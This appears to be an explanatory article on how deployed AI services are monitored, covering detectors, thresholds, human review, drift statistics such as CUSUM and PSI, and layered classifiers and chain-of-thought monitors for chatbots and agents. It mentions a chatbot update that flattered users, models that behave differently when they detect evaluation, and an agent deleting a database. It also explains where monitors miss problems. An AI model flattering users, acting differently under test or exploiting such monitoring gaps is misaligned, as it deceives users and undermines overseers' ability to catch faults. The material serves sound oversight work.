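# Automated anomaly alerts, human review and compliance monitoring of AI services

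## How an anomaly in a running AI service leads to a human review

An AI service is an AI system in live use, together with the software, data and people around it, such as a chatbot with its servers and support staff, or a bank's credit model with the pipeline that feeds it. Organisations mostly monitor these services automatically. A program called a detector measures some feature of the data, the outputs, the users' behaviour or the system's own actions, and compares it with a standard. When the resulting score or test statistic crosses a threshold, the software issues an alert. Some alerts go to a person for review, which means examining the alert and its context and then making a decision.

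Detectors look for anomalies and violations, which are easy to confuse. An anomaly is an observation or pattern that departs from a stated baseline, such as last month's traffic. A violation is an event that breaks a law, rule or policy, whether or not it looks unusual.

### Why tests before release do not settle the matter

An AI system can do well in tests before release and still have problems afterwards. In late April 2025 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, updated GPT-4o, the model that then ran the chatbot. OpenAI later said that its offline evaluations "generally looked good" and that a trial with a small number of users suggested they liked the new version. Some expert testers, however, felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The programmer and blogger Willison (2025) thought the company's biggest mistake was to trust the automated results over the testers' judgment. According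 to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, the testers had instructions to check tone and style but none about flattery. After the release, users complained that the model fawned on them, and OpenAI withdrew the update.

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), report AI 800-4 of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives more general reasons. Most tests take place in controlled settings, which cannot reproduce the variety of real use. The same input can produce different outputs. A model in service also works alongside cloud servers, tools and other software that a test of the model alone leaves out. Researchers have also found models that can tell when they are being evaluated, so these models may behave differently in tests than in use.

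Even a perfect test would become outdated because of drift, a change over time in a system's inputs, its outputs or the relation between them. Drift can degrade a model that nobody has changed. Ordinary software monitoring may miss it because the service stays up and returns well-formed answers while the answers get worse.

### What monitoring covers

Rao and colleagues define monitoring broadly, as any measurement, continuous or not, of a system after it has gone into at least partial operation. They cover only the system and the components that interact directly with it, not matters such as economic trends or how widely people adopt AI.

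Their method was to collect what practitioners and researchers had said and sort it. Staff at NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation began with 23 papers and drafted a set of categories, partly with the help of three language models. In April and May 2025 they held three online workshops: one for 33 federal specialists, one for 26 outside experts and one for 157 members of a NIST consortium. (These figures add up to 216, although the report elsewhere puts the total above 250.) People at the largest workshop proposed their own categories before they saw the draft. Two reviewers then coded the workshop statements by theme, while the literature review grew to 87 papers. Six categories came out of this:

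- Functionality monitoring asks whether the system still works as intended.
- Operational monitoring asks whether the infrastructure delivers a consistent service.
- Human factors monitoring concerns the way people and the system interact, including the quality and transparency of outputs.
- Security monitoring looks for openings to attack and misuse.
- Compliance monitoring measures whether the running system adheres to laws, standards and policies.
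- Large-scale impacts monitoring concerns wide downstream effects, and whether the system promotes human flourishing.

The categories overlap, as the report acknowledges. Using a chatbot to plan an assault, for example, falls under security because it is misuse, and under compliance because it breaks the provider's usage policy. The workshops and papers contained comparatively few statements about compliance, and those dealt more with what to look for than with how to look for it. Participants said that many organisations do not monitor for breaches of their terms of service at all. NIST staff recorded this in notes of what people in the field told them, so it does not establish how common the problem is.

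### One conversation, from log to action

Suppose a man writes to a chatbot on three evenings. On the first, he complains about a former manager. On the second, he asks when the reception desk of a certain office building closes, and on the third, he asks how long the police usually take to reach that part of town. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes first-hand how one large provider handles such conversations, but it gives no figures for how many enter or leave each stage of the process.

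This process depends on the log, which stores the man's messages, the chatbot's replies, the account and the time. Anything the service fails to record cannot be recovered later. If the log stores the three evenings as separate conversations without linking them to one account, nobody will see them together. Participants in Rao and colleagues' workshops complained of this kind of fragmentation in services whose parts run on different machines. They also worried about privacy, and reasonably so, since a log detailed enough to show the man's pattern also holds a great deal about people who have done nothing wrong.

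Next, a detector scores all or part of the record, producing a number or a category. OpenAI lists classifiers (models that sort content into categories), reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known files. Microsoft's documentation of its abuse monitoring describes scores that rise with the volume and severity of harmful content and with recurring conduct, such as repeated attempts to get round a model's safeguards. Most of the context is lost at this stage. A detector that reads one message at a time would give the man three low scores. OpenAI admitted in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that it had failed to block some content, usually because a classifier had rated the content as less severe than it was.

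A conversation is flagged only if its score reaches the threshold, so one that falls just short is treated the same as a plainly harmless one. The organisation sets the threshold, and lowering it catches more real cases but also flags more harmless conversations. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it was still tuning its thresholds for blocking content.

If the third evening's score crosses the threshold, the detector sends an alert that ideally includes the passage, the score and the rule behind it. The problem at this stage is mainly detection delay, the time between the start of a problem and the first alert about it. In the man's case, the delay is two days if the trouble began with the first message, and longer if the detector runs once a week. Reviewers can also miss an alert among its duplicates. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), a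 review of 94 academic and industry sources, lists merging several alerts from one failure as an open problem.

Triage is the first sorting of alerts by urgency and credibility, and either software or people can do it. It sets the order in which alerts are handled and closes some immediately. A real case with a low rank may wait until it is too late to act. Large volumes of alerts also cause alert fatigue, a gradual decline in attention and response when people receive many alerts that need no action.

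The reviewer gets the alert and, if available, the context that the score left out. At OpenAI, trained staff look at the content, the surrounding conversation and any pattern of behaviour over time, because automated systems may pick up a signal without capturing intent. They may find a violation or a sign that the user could become violent. They also do some of the triage, since they can dismiss a case, give it a low priority or pass it on for closer human review. They see only what was logged. At Microsoft, authorised employees can confirm or correct the software's classification, but no such human review takes place for customers whom the company has approved for "modified abuse monitoring".

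After a reviewer decides, OpenAI can take actions such as disabling the account, banning the user's other accounts and trying to stop him from opening new ones. If a case shows signs of serious real-world harm, staff investigate further and assess the risk against structured criteria. If they find an imminent and credible risk to others, the company notifies the police. It keeps its criteria for referral flexible because a user may never state the target, the means and the timing. The man in the example has stated none of them, so a reviewer could reasonably decide for or against referral. Action can come too late, and it can also be taken against the wrong person, so OpenAI lets users appeal.

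Review decisions and appeals lead to new thresholds, new rules or new training examples for the classifier. Almost all of these corrections come from conversations that a detector had already flagged. The detector can therefore improve for years on the kinds of cases it sometimes catches without getting better at the kinds it misses, unless someone searches for missed cases separately.

Naveed and colleagues found that software does most of the detection and alerting, while people still do much of the setup and investigation. Of the 78 sources in their review that presented a monitoring approach or tool, 45 included no formal evaluation of it, and most of those were vendors' product pages. Only nine reported an evaluation in live production.

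### Three routes to a reviewer

An alert can send a case to a human reviewer when activity departs from a baseline, such as when an account that normally sends twenty messages a day sends two thousand. This method doesn't require knowing in advance what wrongdoing looks like, so it is useful for detecting new kinds. It also means that the alert shows only that something changed, and a person has to find out whether the change matters.

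A match to a known violation is far more specific than an anomaly because it tells the reviewer what the suspected offence is. OpenAI (2025) uses blocklists from partners such as the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works against child sexual abuse material online, to detect and report such material. However, a blocklist can only catch material that has already been added to it. Classifiers trained on labelled examples of past violations also belong in this category, because they measure resemblance to known violations rather than distance from normal use. They make more mistakes than matching against a list of fingerprints does.

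People can also report problems. OpenAI's *Usage Policies* mention a way to report misuse, and users' complaints exposed the problem with the GPT-4o update. A report is not an alert in the strict sense, because no threshold produced it, and it can therefore bring in cases that every detector missed. Reports depend on someone noticing a problem and taking the trouble to report it, which a user planning an attack in a private chat will not do.

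The difference between an anomaly and a violation matters most on the first of these routes. On the day after a mass shooting, questions about shootings will rise far above their baseline. A detector that flags the surge has worked correctly, but a reviewer who opens the conversations will mostly find frightened people trying to understand the news. A violation can also look ordinary. If the man in the three-evening conversation is planning an attack, he is breaking the rules with questions that any visitor to the building might ask. OpenAI calls recognizing risks that only become clear over time a difficult, long-term challenge. A violation can even be part of the baseline. If a hiring model has marked down applicants from one ethnic group since its first day, a detector that watches for change won't flag the violation, because today's scores will look just like yesterday's.

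### The four possible outcomes

Any case that passes a detector either is or is not a violation, and the detector either flags it or does not.

| | The case is a violation | The case is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | True positive: a real violation that the detector caught | False positive: a false alarm |
| **Not flagged** | False negative: a missed violation | True negative: a harmless case left alone |

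Several measures follow from the table. Sensitivity is the share of real violations that the detector flags, and one minus sensitivity is the false-negative rate. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the detector flags, and one minus that rate is specificity. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real violations. When precision is low, reviewers spend most of their time on false alarms. The base rate is the share of all cases that are violations. When violations are rare, even a detector with high sensitivity may produce mostly false alarms.

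Whether an alert counts as a false positive depends on what the detector is for. The surge of questions after the shooting is a true positive for a detector of unusual traffic but a false positive for a detector of people who plan violence. Filling in the table also requires a verdict on every case, including the unflagged cases in the bottom row, which nobody has read. Those numbers are largely guesswork unless the organisation reviews a sample of the unflagged cases.

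### What oversight needs besides alerts

Oversight is supervision by people who understand the system, can intervene and are accountable for the result. Alerts give these people information, but the organisation must still provide the people and give them the power to intervene. Naveed and colleagues conclude that monitoring depends on accurate detection, clearly assigned responsibilities, access to context, proper escalation procedures and an organisation able to act on the findings. Gaps in organisation and skill were among the difficulties their sources reported most often. These gaps were reported in 30 sources, compared with 15 for poor alerts and badly set thresholds.

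One participant quoted by Rao and colleagues said it was unclear what the plan is once someone has detected an anomaly, and another asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?" OpenAI sends conversations in which users seem to be planning to harm others to a small team with the authority to ban accounts. Many alerts don't go to anyone with that kind of authority. For example, the engineer on duty at night may see that a chatbot has begun to give out customers' addresses, but if only a manager asleep in another time zone is allowed to switch it off, the leak can continue until morning.

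To understand an anomaly, staff must know the system well enough to tell a broken sensor from a broken model. The workshop participants found it hard to hire such people and to train existing employees. A particular person must also answer for the cases the service missed and the users it wrongly banned. The law imposes some of these duties, and outsiders can check whether an organisation meets them, but legal enforcement and outside checks both require a record of who saw an alert, what they decided and why.

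## Detecting drift and other statistical anomalies

Some alerts concern a service as a whole rather than one conversation or transaction. Suppose a bank uses a model to score loan applications, and its monitoring software issues an alert because applicants' incomes no longer look like last year's, though nothing is wrong with any single application. To judge the alert, the bank's staff need to know what the detector compared, how large the difference was and how often the detector would have raised an alert by chance.

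### What can change, and what shows without labels

Statisticians call the true outcome of a case its label, which for the bank is whether the borrower repaid. A position paper from the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025), distinguishes covariate shift, label shift and concept drift. Monitoring teams also watch for changes in a model's outputs, which engineers call prediction drift.

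| Change | What it means | Example | Visible without labels? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The inputs change, but the relation between inputs and outcomes stays the same | A clinic starts to see older patients | Yes |
| Prediction drift | The model's outputs change | A model rates more patients as high-risk | Yes |
| Label shift | The outcomes become more or less common, but cases with a given outcome look the same as before | Flu spreads in winter | Only by estimation |
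| Concept drift | The same inputs now lead to different outcomes | A new treatment changes which symptoms predict complications | No |

The estimate for label shift uses the model's known error rates. Suppose that before release a model flagged 80% of patients with flu and 10% of patients without it. It now flags 24% of all patients. If q is the share who have flu, then 0.8q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.24, so q is 20%. The calculation fails if the error rates have also changed, and checking whether they have requires labels.

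In practice, a model's inputs and their relation to outcomes tend to change together. A recession, for example, brings a bank different loan applicants and makes any given applicant more likely to default. Dolin and colleagues' test for covariate shift assumes that the relation between inputs and outcomes has stayed the same, and they concede that a monitoring team usually cannot verify this.

Labels often come late. A lender may wait five years to learn whether a five-year loan is repaid. Some labels never come, since a bank that rejects an applicant doesn't find out whether he would have repaid, and a doctor who acts on a model's warning may prevent the outcome the model predicted. Hospitals sometimes use a substitute, such as readmission within 30 days in place of an outcome at 90 days, but the substitute can be noisy, and its link to the real outcome can weaken over time.

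In the 94 sources that Naveed and colleagues reviewed, changes in input features and in predictions were among the most frequently monitored properties. Only two sources covered concept drift, a change in the relation between inputs and correct outputs. Most drift monitoring therefore measures what is easy to observe and does not check whether that relation still holds.

### Comparing a new sample with a reference

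The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares two samples of one numerical feature. For every value x, the software calculates the share of the reference sample at or below x, written F₀(x), and the same share of the new sample, F₁(x). The test statistic is the widest gap between the two:

D = max |F₀(x) − F₁(x)|, taken over all values of x

Suppose that 40% of last year's applicants earned £30,000 or less, that 47% of this month's do, and that the gap is nowhere wider. Then D is 0.07. The detector raises an alert if D exceeds a critical value, which at the 5% significance level is

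1.36 × √((n₀ + n₁) / (n₀n₁))

where n₀ and n₁ are the sizes of the two samples. The 5% level means that when nothing has changed, about one test in twenty will raise an alert anyway.

With 1,000 applicants in each sample, the critical value is 0.061, so a gap of 0.07 triggers an alert. With 100 in each, it is 0.19, and the same gap does not. With 100,000 in each, it is 0.006, so a gap of less than one percentage point can trigger one. A large service can therefore get alerts about real but unimportant differences. Naveed and colleagues list the excessive sensitivity of drift tests at production scale as an open problem in the field.

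The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test handles one feature at a time. Other measures compare whole records but may lack a standard formula for the critical value. Dolin and colleagues recommend a permutation test for such measures. The software measures the distance between the old and new samples, then pools the records, splits them at random into two groups of the original sizes and measures again. It repeats the shuffle and measurement perhaps 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that produce a distance at least as large as the real one. A small p-value means that chance alone would rarely produce such a difference. With 1,000 shuffles the p-value moves in steps of 0.001, so a team that wants alerts only below that level needs many more shuffles.

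Lenders have long used a simpler measure, the population stability index (PSI). The analyst divides a feature into bins and compares the share of cases in each:

PSI = Σ (aᵢ − eᵢ) × ln(aᵢ / eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the share of the reference sample in bin i, aᵢ is the share of the new sample in that bin, and the sum runs over all bins. Every term is zero or positive, so changes in different bins can't cancel out. Suppose 25% of the bank's applicants used to have low incomes, 50% middle and 25% high, and the shares are now 45%, 40% and 15%. The three terms are 0.118, 0.022 and 0.051, which sum to 0.19. A common industry convention sets the alert threshold at 0.2, so this detector would not raise an alert even though the share of low-income applicants had nearly doubled.

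The convention also does not adjust for sample size. Even when nothing has changed, the PSI of a small batch compared with a much larger reference averages roughly the number of bins minus one, divided by the batch size. With ten bins and 50 records, that average is 0.18, so random variation alone brings the index almost to the threshold.

### A month with nothing to find

Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, measured how often drift detectors raise false alarms. He simulated 30 days of monitoring on the Adult Income dataset, a standard benchmark of about 30,000 records with 14 features. Each day's batch was a random sample from the reference data, so every alarm was false. He repeated each run with five random seeds.

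Besides PSI and Kolmogorov–Smirnov, Singh tested two methods that compare many features together, maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) and least-squares density difference (LSDD). The fifth detector, adversarial validation, trains a classifier to tell new records from old ones and raises an alarm if the classifier succeeds too well. The table gives the average number of days out of 30 with a false alarm.

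| Detector | 50 records a day | 100 | 150 | 200 | 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSI, threshold 0.2 | 30.0 | 29.0 | 12.2 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| MMD | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| LSDD | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial validation | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

The population stability index (PSI) raised an alarm every day at 50 records a day, but almost never at 250. A small clinic that adopted a large bank's usual threshold would have a useless detector, and nothing in the software would warn it.

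A detector that raises few false alarms can also miss real drift. In a second set of trials, Singh gradually shifted the ages in the data by 5 to 20 years. MMD, which had rarely raised a false alarm, rarely detected the shift. Kolmogorov–Smirnov detected it on up to 90% of the days in the drift period, and adversarial validation on at most 46%.

The experiment has weaknesses. Fourteen independent tests at the 5% level should produce at least one false alarm on about half of all days, far more than Singh counted for Kolmogorov–Smirnov. Either he required more than one failed test to raise an alarm, or the test gave unusually few false alarms on these data. He also concludes that the Bonferroni correction, which sets a stricter threshold, greatly reduced false alarms, but his detailed counts are the same with and without it at every batch size. The result for PSI is more convincing because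 it is so large and because problems of this kind can be predicted from the arithmetic of small samples.

Singh's records came from a benchmark, not a running service, and few researchers have tested monitoring under live conditions. Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026), in *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*, reviewed 44 studies and found many proposed architectures and prototypes but far fewer evaluations in realistic settings. The false-alarm rates of drift detectors in actual services are therefore mostly unknown to outsiders, and perhaps to many of the organisations that run those services.

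### Adding up evidence over time

A test on each day's batch ignores data from previous days. The control charts that Walter Shewhart devised for factories in the 1920s and 1930s also ignore earlier observations, because they raise an alarm when a single observation falls outside fixed limits, typically three standard deviations from the mean. If a measurement follows a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution and a fault raises its mean by half a standard deviation, a chart with a single upper limit at three standard deviations will take about 160 observations on average to raise an alarm. When there is no fault, it will raise a false alarm about once every 740 observations.

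The cumulative sum procedure, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced, does better by adding up small pieces of evidence. Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, give its modern form. Let f₀ be the probability density of the measurement in normal operation, and f₁ its density after the change that the team wants to catch. After each new observation Xₙ, the software updates a running score W, which starts at zero:

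Wₙ = max{0, Wₙ₋₁ + ln[f₁(Xₙ) / f₀(Xₙ)]}

The CUSUM procedure keeps a running score W and raises an alert when W exceeds a threshold b. For each observation, it adds to W the logarithm of the ratio between the observation's likelihood under the changed density and its likelihood under the normal one. The logarithm is positive when the observation is more likely under the changed density and negative when it is less likely. W can't fall below zero, so a long quiet period doesn't delay the alert for a later fault.

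For a rise of half a standard deviation, with the measurement scaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the logarithm is 0.5X − 0.125. If the first four observations are 0.2, 1.1, −0.3 and 0.9, the first would take the score to −0.025, but the score can't go below 0, so it stays there. It then rises to 0.425, drops to 0.15 and rises to 0.475. Before the fault, the logarithm averages −0.125, so the score tends to fall back to 0. After the fault, it averages 0.125, so the score tends to rise and eventually crosses the threshold.

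Setting b to ln(1,000), about 6.9, guarantees an average of at least 1,000 observations between false alarms. Dolin and colleagues describe a version for control charts that doesn't need densities. It adds up each observation's distance above the target, minus an allowance k. When k is half the expected shift, the two versions differ only in scale.

Both versions require the team to decide in advance what size of change to look for. A CUSUM tuned to a large shift may respond slowly to a small one. For gradual changes, Dolin and colleagues suggest an exponentially weighted moving average, which gives recent observations more weight than old ones.

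### The price of fewer false alarms

A higher threshold means fewer false alarms and a longer detection delay. Statisticians can calculate how much longer. They express the false-alarm rate as the average run length, written γ, which is the expected number of observations before a false alarm when nothing has changed. They express the size of the change as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new density and the old one:

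D(f₁‖f₀) = ∫ f₁(x) ln[f₁(x) / f₀(x)] dx

This is the average value of the logarithm in the CUSUM formula once the change has happened. It measures how much evidence each new observation supplies, in units called nats. If the two densities are the same, it is zero and no detector can tell them apart. When false alarms are rare, the shortest average delay that any detector can achieve is roughly

delay ≈ ln γ / D(f₁‖f₀)

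*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) explains the formula intuitively. A detector that may raise only one false alarm in γ observations has to collect ln γ nats of evidence before it stops, and each observation provides D nats. Gary Lorden proved a limit of this form in 1971 and showed that CUSUM reaches it as γ grows.

For a Gaussian measurement whose mean moves by μ standard deviations, the divergence is μ²/2. A shift of half a standard deviation gives 0.125.

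| Average time between false alarms | ln γ | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 observations | 6.9 | 55 observations |
| 10,000 observations | 9.2 | 74 observations |
| 100,000 observations | 11.5 | 92 observations |

If each observation is an hourly average, the top row means a false alarm every six weeks and a delay of a little over two days. The bottom row means a false alarm every eleven years and a delay of nearly four days. Making false alarms a hundred times rarer less than doubles the delay, which is a good trade-off in many services. It is a poor one if the fault is a chatbot giving out dangerous medical advice, because more people are harmed during the extra day and a half.

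The size of the shift affects detection delay more than the false-alarm rate does. Halving the shift from 0.5 to 0.25 standard deviations cuts the divergence by three quarters, which raises the delay from 55 to about 221 observations at one false alarm per 1,000 observations. Slight deterioration can therefore continue for a long time before even the best detector could reasonably raise an alert.

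These delays are approximations, and at ordinary settings they are too high. Including the smaller terms that the formula omits lowers CUSUM's average delay to roughly 31 observations in the top row and 67 in the bottom row, but hardly changes the difference between the rows. Halme and Koivunen simulated the same shift of half a standard deviation and found that the delay grew with ln γ at the rate the formula predicts.

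The approach also works for language models if there is something suitable to measure. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* uses it to detect when a model starts to make things up, treating each token (a word or part of a word) as one observation. Using 33 features per token, it estimates a divergence of 3.5 nats, which gives a minimum delay of about 1.3 tokens at one false alarm per 100 tokens. The estimate assumes that the features follow a simple Gaussian model, and at that rate a 500-token answer would contain about five false alarms.

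The formula also assumes that the team knows exactly what normal behaviour looks like. Ram and Ramdas (2026), in *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means*, study the case in which normal behaviour could be any member of a family of distributions. The delay then depends on the divergence between the changed behaviour and the closest member of that family. Suppose the mean can vary harmlessly between 0 and 0.3 standard deviations, and a fault moves it to 0.5. The closest normal mean is 0.2 away, so the divergence is 0.02 and the formula gives a delay of about 345 observations, compared with 55 if the normal mean were fixed at 0. Most live services have daily cycles, holidays and marketing campaigns, so their normal behaviour covers a wide family of distributions.

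CUSUM has the smallest worst-case detection delay. In Halme and Koivunen's simulation, the worst case was a change at the very start of monitoring. When the change came later, some other methods with the same false-alarm rate detected it faster. A team whose losses multiply with time, as when one failure sets off others, can use a modified CUSUM that penalises long delays exponentially.

### Two hundred metrics at once

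Few organisations monitor only one metric, and with many metrics, even a strict alert threshold can produce frequent false alarms. Suppose a service has 200 metrics, and the software tests each one every hour and raises an alert when the p-value is below 0.001. The software runs 200 × 24 = 4,800 tests a day, so when nothing is wrong, it will raise an average of 4,800 × 0.001 = 4.8 false alarms a day. If the metrics are independent, fewer than one day in a hundred will pass without a false alarm.

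The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. To get one false alarm per 1,000 hours across all 200 metrics, the team has to limit each metric to one per 200,000 hours. By the formula above, this lengthens the delay in detecting a half-deviation shift from 55 hours to about 98. Adding metrics to cover more of the service therefore slows detection on each one, unless the team accepts more false alarms.

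Dolin and colleagues point to newer methods, SAFFRON and e-BH, that control the false discovery rate, the expected share of alerts that are false. A team that can investigate ten alerts a week and tolerate one being false may prefer these methods to the Bonferroni correction, which is designed to prevent almost any false alarm and becomes very strict when there are thousands of metrics.

Real metrics are rarely independent. Response time, queue length and the number of abandoned chats rise together when a server slows down. False alarms will still average 4.8 a day, but they will tend to come in bursts, with quiet days between them.

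Monitoring many metrics can also speed up detection. If a single fault shifts ten independent metrics by half a standard deviation each, a detector that adds up the evidence from all ten gets 1.25 nats per hour instead of 0.125, and the delay given by the formula falls from 55 hours to about six. But the team would have to know in advance which ten metrics shift together. If it doesn't, Halme and Koivunen explain, the detector has to determine which metrics have changed as well as whether any have, and this gets harder as the number of metrics grows.

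### The case for formal tests

Dolin and colleagues propose that hospitals monitor AI tools with "statistically valid" methods, meaning reproducible methods with stated error rates and assumptions. They cite a review which found that only 9% of the AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after release. According to the paper, clinicians check performance manually and only occasionally, usually by looking at averages, and patients may already have been harmed by the time clinicians notice a decline.

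In their scheme, the hospital first tests whether the data have changed at all, with the null hypothesis that the distributions before and after release are the same. If the test finds a change, the hospital tests whether the model has become worse. The null hypothesis is then M₀ − M₁ ≤ τ, where M₀ and M₁ are the model's performance before and after release and τ is the largest drop that clinicians will accept. This tolerance matters because it makes someone decide beforehand how much deterioration is acceptable, whereas a test for any difference at all will find one if the sample is large enough.

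An average can hide a serious failure in a small group. Suppose a model's error rate triples from 5% to 15% for a group that makes up 2% of patients and stays at 5% for everyone else. The overall error rate rises only to 5.2%. Dolin and colleagues therefore also propose marking each prediction as right or wrong and testing whether the errors have shifted to different kinds of patients. They say that finding the affected group automatically is still an unsolved problem, and every test of performance needs labels. To reduce the number of labels needed, they suggest asking experts to label the most informative cases for the hospital, such as those on which the model is least certain.

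A model that keeps learning from new data could adapt to drift without waiting for an alert, but it needs a steady supply of labels, it can adapt to random noise, and regulators may be unable to tell which version made a given decision. Bayesian change-point detection gives a probability that a change has occurred, but it depends on prior assumptions that hospitals can seldom justify. Conformal methods, which track whether a model's stated uncertainty still matches new cases, need few assumptions about how the data are distributed, but they do assume that the order of the cases carries no information. That is doubtful in a hospital, where admissions vary with seasons and outbreaks.

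The paper makes a good case for stating error rates, since a hospital that knows its detector will raise one false alarm a month can plan staff time for it. But those rates depend on the proposed tests' assumptions, including that the cases within each period are independent. Ten scans from one patient, or a hundred from a scanner with a faulty setting, carry less information than the same number of independent cases, so a test that treats them as independent will raise too many alarms. The paper doesn't show that hospitals which adopt its method catch more failures. It also leaves out language models, whose answers vary from one run to the next and often have no single correct label.

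### Thresholds and baselines in practice

Engineers still set many alert thresholds largely by judgment. Nineteen of the sources Naveed and colleagues reviewed offered some help with alert quality, including thresholds that adapt to recent data. But practitioners continued to report false and badly prioritised alerts, and too many of these lead to alert fatigue. Naveed and colleagues warn that adding monitors or making them more sensitive often creates more investigation without improving the response.

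They recommend that a team set a provisional threshold from past data only after checking that the data still resemble current conditions, including the season. The team should then test the threshold on data from a later period. A threshold tested on the data used to set it will look better than it is, because it has been fitted to chance variations in that data.

Duplicate alerts are difficult for a related reason. If an upstream supplier starts sending incomes in pence instead of pounds, the bank's detectors may raise separate alerts about income, debt-to-income ratio, model scores and approval rate, with no indication that the four share a cause. To merge them, the software needs a map of how data flow through the service. None of the sources in Naveed and colleagues' review monitored every layer of a system, from data preparation to business effects. Finding the root cause of a problem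 across several components was the most common difficulty, mentioned in 31 of the 94 sources.

The choice of baseline can cause problems that no threshold will fix. If a team compares each week with the launch period, the detector will keep raising alerts about every permanent, harmless change, such as a new branch in a university town. If it compares each month with the one before, gradual decline can go unnoticed. A model whose accuracy falls by half a percentage point a month loses six points in a year, but each monthly comparison shows a drop of only half a point. Thresholds that adapt to recent data can miss gradual decline in the same way.

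A baseline can also be bad from the start. If an engineer uses the first month of operation as the reference, and a data feed was broken for two weeks of it, the detector will treat the broken feed as normal and may raise an alert when the team repairs it. Model updates bring a similar risk, because a new model is supposed to behave differently and the team will usually reset the baseline after releasing one. If OpenAI had reset a baseline just after the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter its users, the detector would have treated flattery as normal in later comparisons.

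### Drift without harm, harm without drift

Even a drift detector with no false alarms and no delay would raise alerts about harmless changes. For example, a tax-advice chatbot gets different questions in January than in June, but it may answer both equally well.

A shift in the inputs can even make a model more accurate. If the bank's new applicants mostly have long and complete credit histories, the model may make fewer mistakes, but the detector will raise the same alert as it would for applicants with no credit history. Linking a detected shift to its effects on the model and the business is another open problem, according to Naveed and colleagues. Without labels or other evidence of outcomes, the person who opens the alert has little basis for judging whether the shift is helpful or harmful.

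Drift detection raises no alert for harm that was present from the start. If a hiring model has marked down one ethnic group since its first day, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov gap between this week's scores and the launch period's is close to zero, and so is the population stability index. The CUSUM score keeps falling back to zero because each week's results match what the baseline predicts. Better statistics would not help, since all of these methods test for change from the past and the model's bias has not changed.

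To find such a bias, the company has to compare the model with something other than its own history. It can compare the model's results across ethnic groups, which requires a record of each applicant's group. Dolin and colleagues also describe a test against a fixed specification, where the null hypothesis is that current performance is at or above a set minimum, regardless of performance at launch. The company would have to run this test separately for each group, because a model that performs badly for a minority can still meet the minimum on average. Someone also has to choose the minimum, which can't be determined from data on past performance.

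## Using classifiers and language models to flag conversations and agent actions

A drift detector compares a whole service with its own past, so it will barely respond when one user plans an assault or one AI agent deletes a database. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks with tools, for example by editing files and running commands on a programmer's computer. To catch single events, providers need detectors that check individual messages and actions. A large service produces far too many of these for people to read, and running a capable language model on every one is slow and expensive, so providers use detectors in layers, starting with the cheapest.

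### From a cheap filter to a person

In 2001, Viola and Jones used layered classifiers to find objects in images. The first layer needed little computation and rejected the vast majority of negative examples, which left the heavier computation for the ambiguous ones. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes how researchers have adapted the idea to language models. The first layer can be a probe, a very small classifier whose input is a model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while it processes a text. Because the model computes these numbers anyway, a probe adds almost no computation. In one experiment that the paper cites, a probe backed by a language-model classifier achieved most of the language model's performance with little more computation than the probe alone.

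Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, describe how AI providers combine such layers. Filters and fast classifiers screen inputs and outputs in real time. Slower classifiers then analyse the flagged interactions, and offline monitors go through the stored logs from time to time, looking for failures that the real-time classifiers can't detect. People handle what remains. Details vary, but the layers usually look something like this (a tool call is an agent's request to use a tool, such as a command or a web search):

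| Layer | What it usually reads | When it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap filter on all traffic | One message or answer, or the model's activations | Before the user gets the answer |
| Slower model on what the filter flags | The conversation so far, tool calls, sometimes the model's written reasoning | Before an action runs, or soon after the session |
| Periodic analysis of stored logs | Many conversations, grouped by account or pattern | Hours to weeks later |
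| People | Flagged cases and whatever context the log holds | After an alert |

The layers that act earliest have the least context. In the case of the man who wrote on three evenings, a real-time filter checks each harmless-looking message separately. A slower model that processes whole conversations also misses the connection if he started a new conversation each evening. Only an analysis that groups stored conversations by account can connect the three messages, and it runs after the chatbot has answered him.

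A slower model that reviews only what a filter flags can correct the filter's false alarms but not its misses. Log analysis can catch some of those misses if it covers all the stored traffic, not just the flagged part.

Timing matters more with agents than with chatbots, because a chatbot's bad answer may do harm later or not at all, while a deletion takes effect when the command runs. A monitor that checks each command before it runs can prevent the damage, but the agent has to wait for the result. A monitor that reads the finished session can take longer and use everything in it, including the chain of thought, the text in which many models work through a problem before they answer. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), monitoring this reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone.

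The automated layers miss many problems. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of production incidents. That study did not count policy violations as such, and the share could be quite different for them.

### Abuse monitoring at Microsoft

Microsoft says it filters prompts and answers in real time for the AI models it sells to businesses through its Azure cloud, including OpenAI's. Separately, when its abuse monitoring system finds signs of recurring misuse, it may select a sample of the customer's prompts and answers for review. Software, including language models, reviews the sample by default, and people carry out additional reviews where necessary.

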